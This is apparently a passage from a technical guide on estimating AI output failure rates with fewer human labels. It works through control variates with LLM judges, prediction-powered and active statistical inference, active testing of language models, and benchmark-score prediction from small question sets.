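If an LLM judge or automatic metric has graded the whole pool, a team can check whether its random sample is better or worse than the pool by the judge's standards, then adjust the human figure. Statisticians call such a score a control variate:

rate = *ȳ* + *λ* (*f̄* in the pool − *f̄* in the sample)

where *ȳ* is the share of the sample that people judge bad, *f̄* is the share the judge fails, and *λ* sets the strength of the adjustment.

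The earlier judge, which passes 90% of good outputs and fails 90% of bad ones, fails 15.6% of the pool. Suppose that in a random sample of 40, people label 4 outputs bad (10%) and the judge fails 8 (20%). The judge's failure rate is higher in the sample than in the pool, so the estimate should be below 10%. With *λ* = 0.4, it is 10% + 0.4 × (15.6% − 20%) = 8.2%.

The best *λ* is the covariance between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. For this judge it is about 0.4, which reduces the standard error from 4.0 to 3.3 points. With *λ* = 1, the standard error would rise to 4.8 points even though the judge agrees with people 90% of the time, because its 93 false alarms add more noise than its 63 correct flags remove.

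In a large pool, the best *λ* reduces the number of reviews needed by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the judge and people. This judge's correlation is 0.56, which means about 32% fewer reviews. A correlation of 0.3 would mean only 9% fewer.

Saldías and colleagues got their best results by combining control variates with proportional allocation by document. In a final test on new data, the average error was 21% lower than with random sampling for Chinese–English and 7% lower for both English–German and English–Russian. The spread of the errors was still nearly as large as the average error, so the method could easily give a worse estimate than random sampling on any one sample. Estimating the covariance from the same labels can also introduce error. Saldías and colleagues advise care with 30 labels or fewer, although they noticed no harm in samples of about that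 size.

Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, uses a similar adjustment and adds confidence intervals and significance tests. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, used it to estimate the quality difference between pairs of translation systems on six datasets. The 95% confidence intervals from an LLM judge alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding 20 to 200 human labels brought this close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than those from the human labels alone.

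Gao and colleagues also found that, with few labels, the usual significance test can produce false positives too often, so they propose a permutation test instead. Reviewing different inputs for each system wasted labels, because it increased the variance for nearly every pair of systems. When they used human labels alone, the average increase ranged from 16% to 181% across the datasets.

Some AI judges agree with people too rarely to help much. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. The paper's method trains a classifier to predict where the judge will agree with people, so that the analysis can leave out the judge's less reliable verdicts.

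### Reviewing more outputs where the judge is likely to be wrong

The judge's grades can also determine which outputs people review. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give an estimator that stays unbiased when they do:

rate = (1/*N*) Σ [*f*ᵢ + (*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ) × *ξ*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ], summed over the whole pool

Here *f*ᵢ is the judge's prediction for output *i*, *y*ᵢ is the human label, and *ξ*ᵢ is 1 if people reviewed the output and 0 otherwise. The calculation starts from the failure rate the judge predicts, then corrects it using the judge's mistakes on the reviewed outputs, each weighted by the inverse of the output's inclusion probability. Because *ξ*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ averages 1 over repeated draws, the judge's predictions cancel out on average, leaving only the human labels. If *f*ᵢ is 0 for every output, this is the inverse-probability estimator. If every output has the same inclusion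 probability, it is prediction-powered inference with *λ* = 1.

Suppose people review 20 of the 156 outputs that the judge fails and 20 of the 844 that it passes. Each review then stands for 7.8 outputs in the first group and 42.2 in the second. If reviewers find 12 false alarms and no missed failures, the estimate is

(156 − 12 × 7.8) / 1,000 = 6.2%

This design has a standard error of 2.4 points, about what 111 random reviews would give. It is better than any allocation among kinds A to D because the judge's verdict predicts quality better than the kind does. But the estimate would jump to 10.5% if one of the 20 passed outputs were bad. That happens in about 15% of samples, because the judge misses 7 bad outputs in the pool. When the sample contains none of them, the estimate tends to be too low, and a standard error calculated from the sample will also be too small.

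The estimator is unbiased under these conditions:

- Every output has a known inclusion probability above zero, and a random draw decides whether people review it.
- The judge's prediction for an output doesn't depend on that output's own label. A team can improve the judge during the review, but only with labels it already has.
- The human labels are correct.

The usual confidence intervals also require enough labels for the estimate to be roughly normally distributed. If earlier labels affect which outputs people review next, the intervals need a different justification. Zrnic and Candès provide one for their method. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) provides one for rankings in which earlier votes help decide which models to compare next.

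The best inclusion probabilities are proportional to the expected size of the judge's error. A model's uncertainty can be used to estimate this, but it may be close to zero for an output that the model gets wrong, which would give that output a very large weight if it were sampled. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix these probabilities with uniform ones. With a budget of 40 from 1,000 and an even mix, every output has at least a 2% chance of selection, so no weight exceeds 50. The mix also ensures that people sometimes see outputs the judge is confident about.

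In experiments on opinion surveys, census records and protein data, the method needed over 80% fewer labels than estimates made without a model's predictions. The savings may not carry over to open-ended text. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) finds that the benefit of mixing cheap and expensive ratings depends on how often the cheap rater is wrong, how unevenly its errors are spread, and how much the expensive ratings vary. If the cheap rater is about equally likely to be wrong on every output, there is little reason to favour some outputs over others when choosing which get expensive ratings.

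### Active testing of language models

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar way to estimate a model's average error. A program picks test inputs one at a time, favouring those expected to be most informative, and weights the results to remove the bias this causes.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation needed for active testing enough to make it practical for language models. A second model, which has seen a few labelled examples, predicts the correct label for every input. The more its prediction differs from that of the model being tested, the more likely the input is to be sampled. The second model can be much smaller. A version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing one with 70 billion. On four text-classification tasks, the squared error of the estimate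 was typically 32% lower than with random sampling, which means the error itself was about 18% lower.

The method did badly in one case, when the larger model was used to test itself on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced this to incorrect labels. Of the 136 reviews where the tested model had the highest loss, 67% were mislabelled, and the problem disappeared when they removed all 136. A team estimating a failure rate shouldn't do the same, because that would also remove real failures. It could instead ask a second person to check the labels that affect the estimate most.

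Active testing was also unreliable when models wrote longer answers. Liu and colleagues adapted Berrada and colleagues' method to such answers on four benchmarks, and neither of their two versions beat random sampling. They attribute this to the individual weights, which become very large when the second model misjudges which questions are hard. They therefore chose to sample from groups and give every output in a group the same weight. They tested only questions with checkable answers, so it remains uncertain how well either approach works on open-ended writing.

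### Predicting a benchmark score from 50 questions

Results from earlier models can also reduce the number of labels needed. If many models have answered every question in a benchmark, a program can learn how results on a few questions relate to the full score, then predict a new model's score from its results on those questions.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. In one test, they fitted the methods to a random selection of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In the other, they fitted the methods to the worst half and predicted the scores of the best 30%. The table shows the average error in percentage points when each new model answered 50 questions.

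| Method | Similar models | Better models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random questions and a regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets and a regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| k-medoids, weighted by cluster size | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| k-medoids and item response theory | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When the models were similar, choosing questions at random and fitting a regression did better than choosing questions in more elaborate ways. The advantage came from learning how the questions relate to the full score, and searching through 10,000 sets of questions added little. Weighting each cluster's central question by the cluster's size did slightly worse than a plain average over randomly chosen questions.

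When the new models were better than the earlier ones, the regressions were off by about 13 points, because they were fitted to weak models and the same relationship didn't hold for strong ones. Using more questions hardly helped. With 200 random questions, the regression was still off by 11.1 points, while a simple average was off by 2.0.

Only augmented inverse propensity weighting still beat the random average, on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It uses earlier models' results to predict the new model's result on each question, then corrects those predictions with the new model's results on a random sample. This is the same idea as in Zrnic and Candès's estimator, so poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't produce a lasting bias. But its advantage was modest and nearly disappeared with 200 questions.

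Zhang and colleagues also say that random sampling beats every other method if it gets twice as many questions, even when the models are similar. Their averages don't fully support this, since the error was 3.3 points with 100 random questions and 2.9 points with the regression on 50. The claim does hold for better models, and reviewing more random questions may be easier than fitting any of these methods.

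Newer work tries to make such predictions usable in more cases. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) predicts scores even when earlier models answered different questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others and estimates how reliable each prediction is.

A team that reviews successive versions of a product faces the same risk. It could use people's labels of the old version's outputs to predict how the new version will do on the same inputs. But predictions fitted to earlier results are least reliable when the new version is better, as it should be. The team should therefore also review a random sample of the new version's outputs and use the labels from that sample to correct the predictions.
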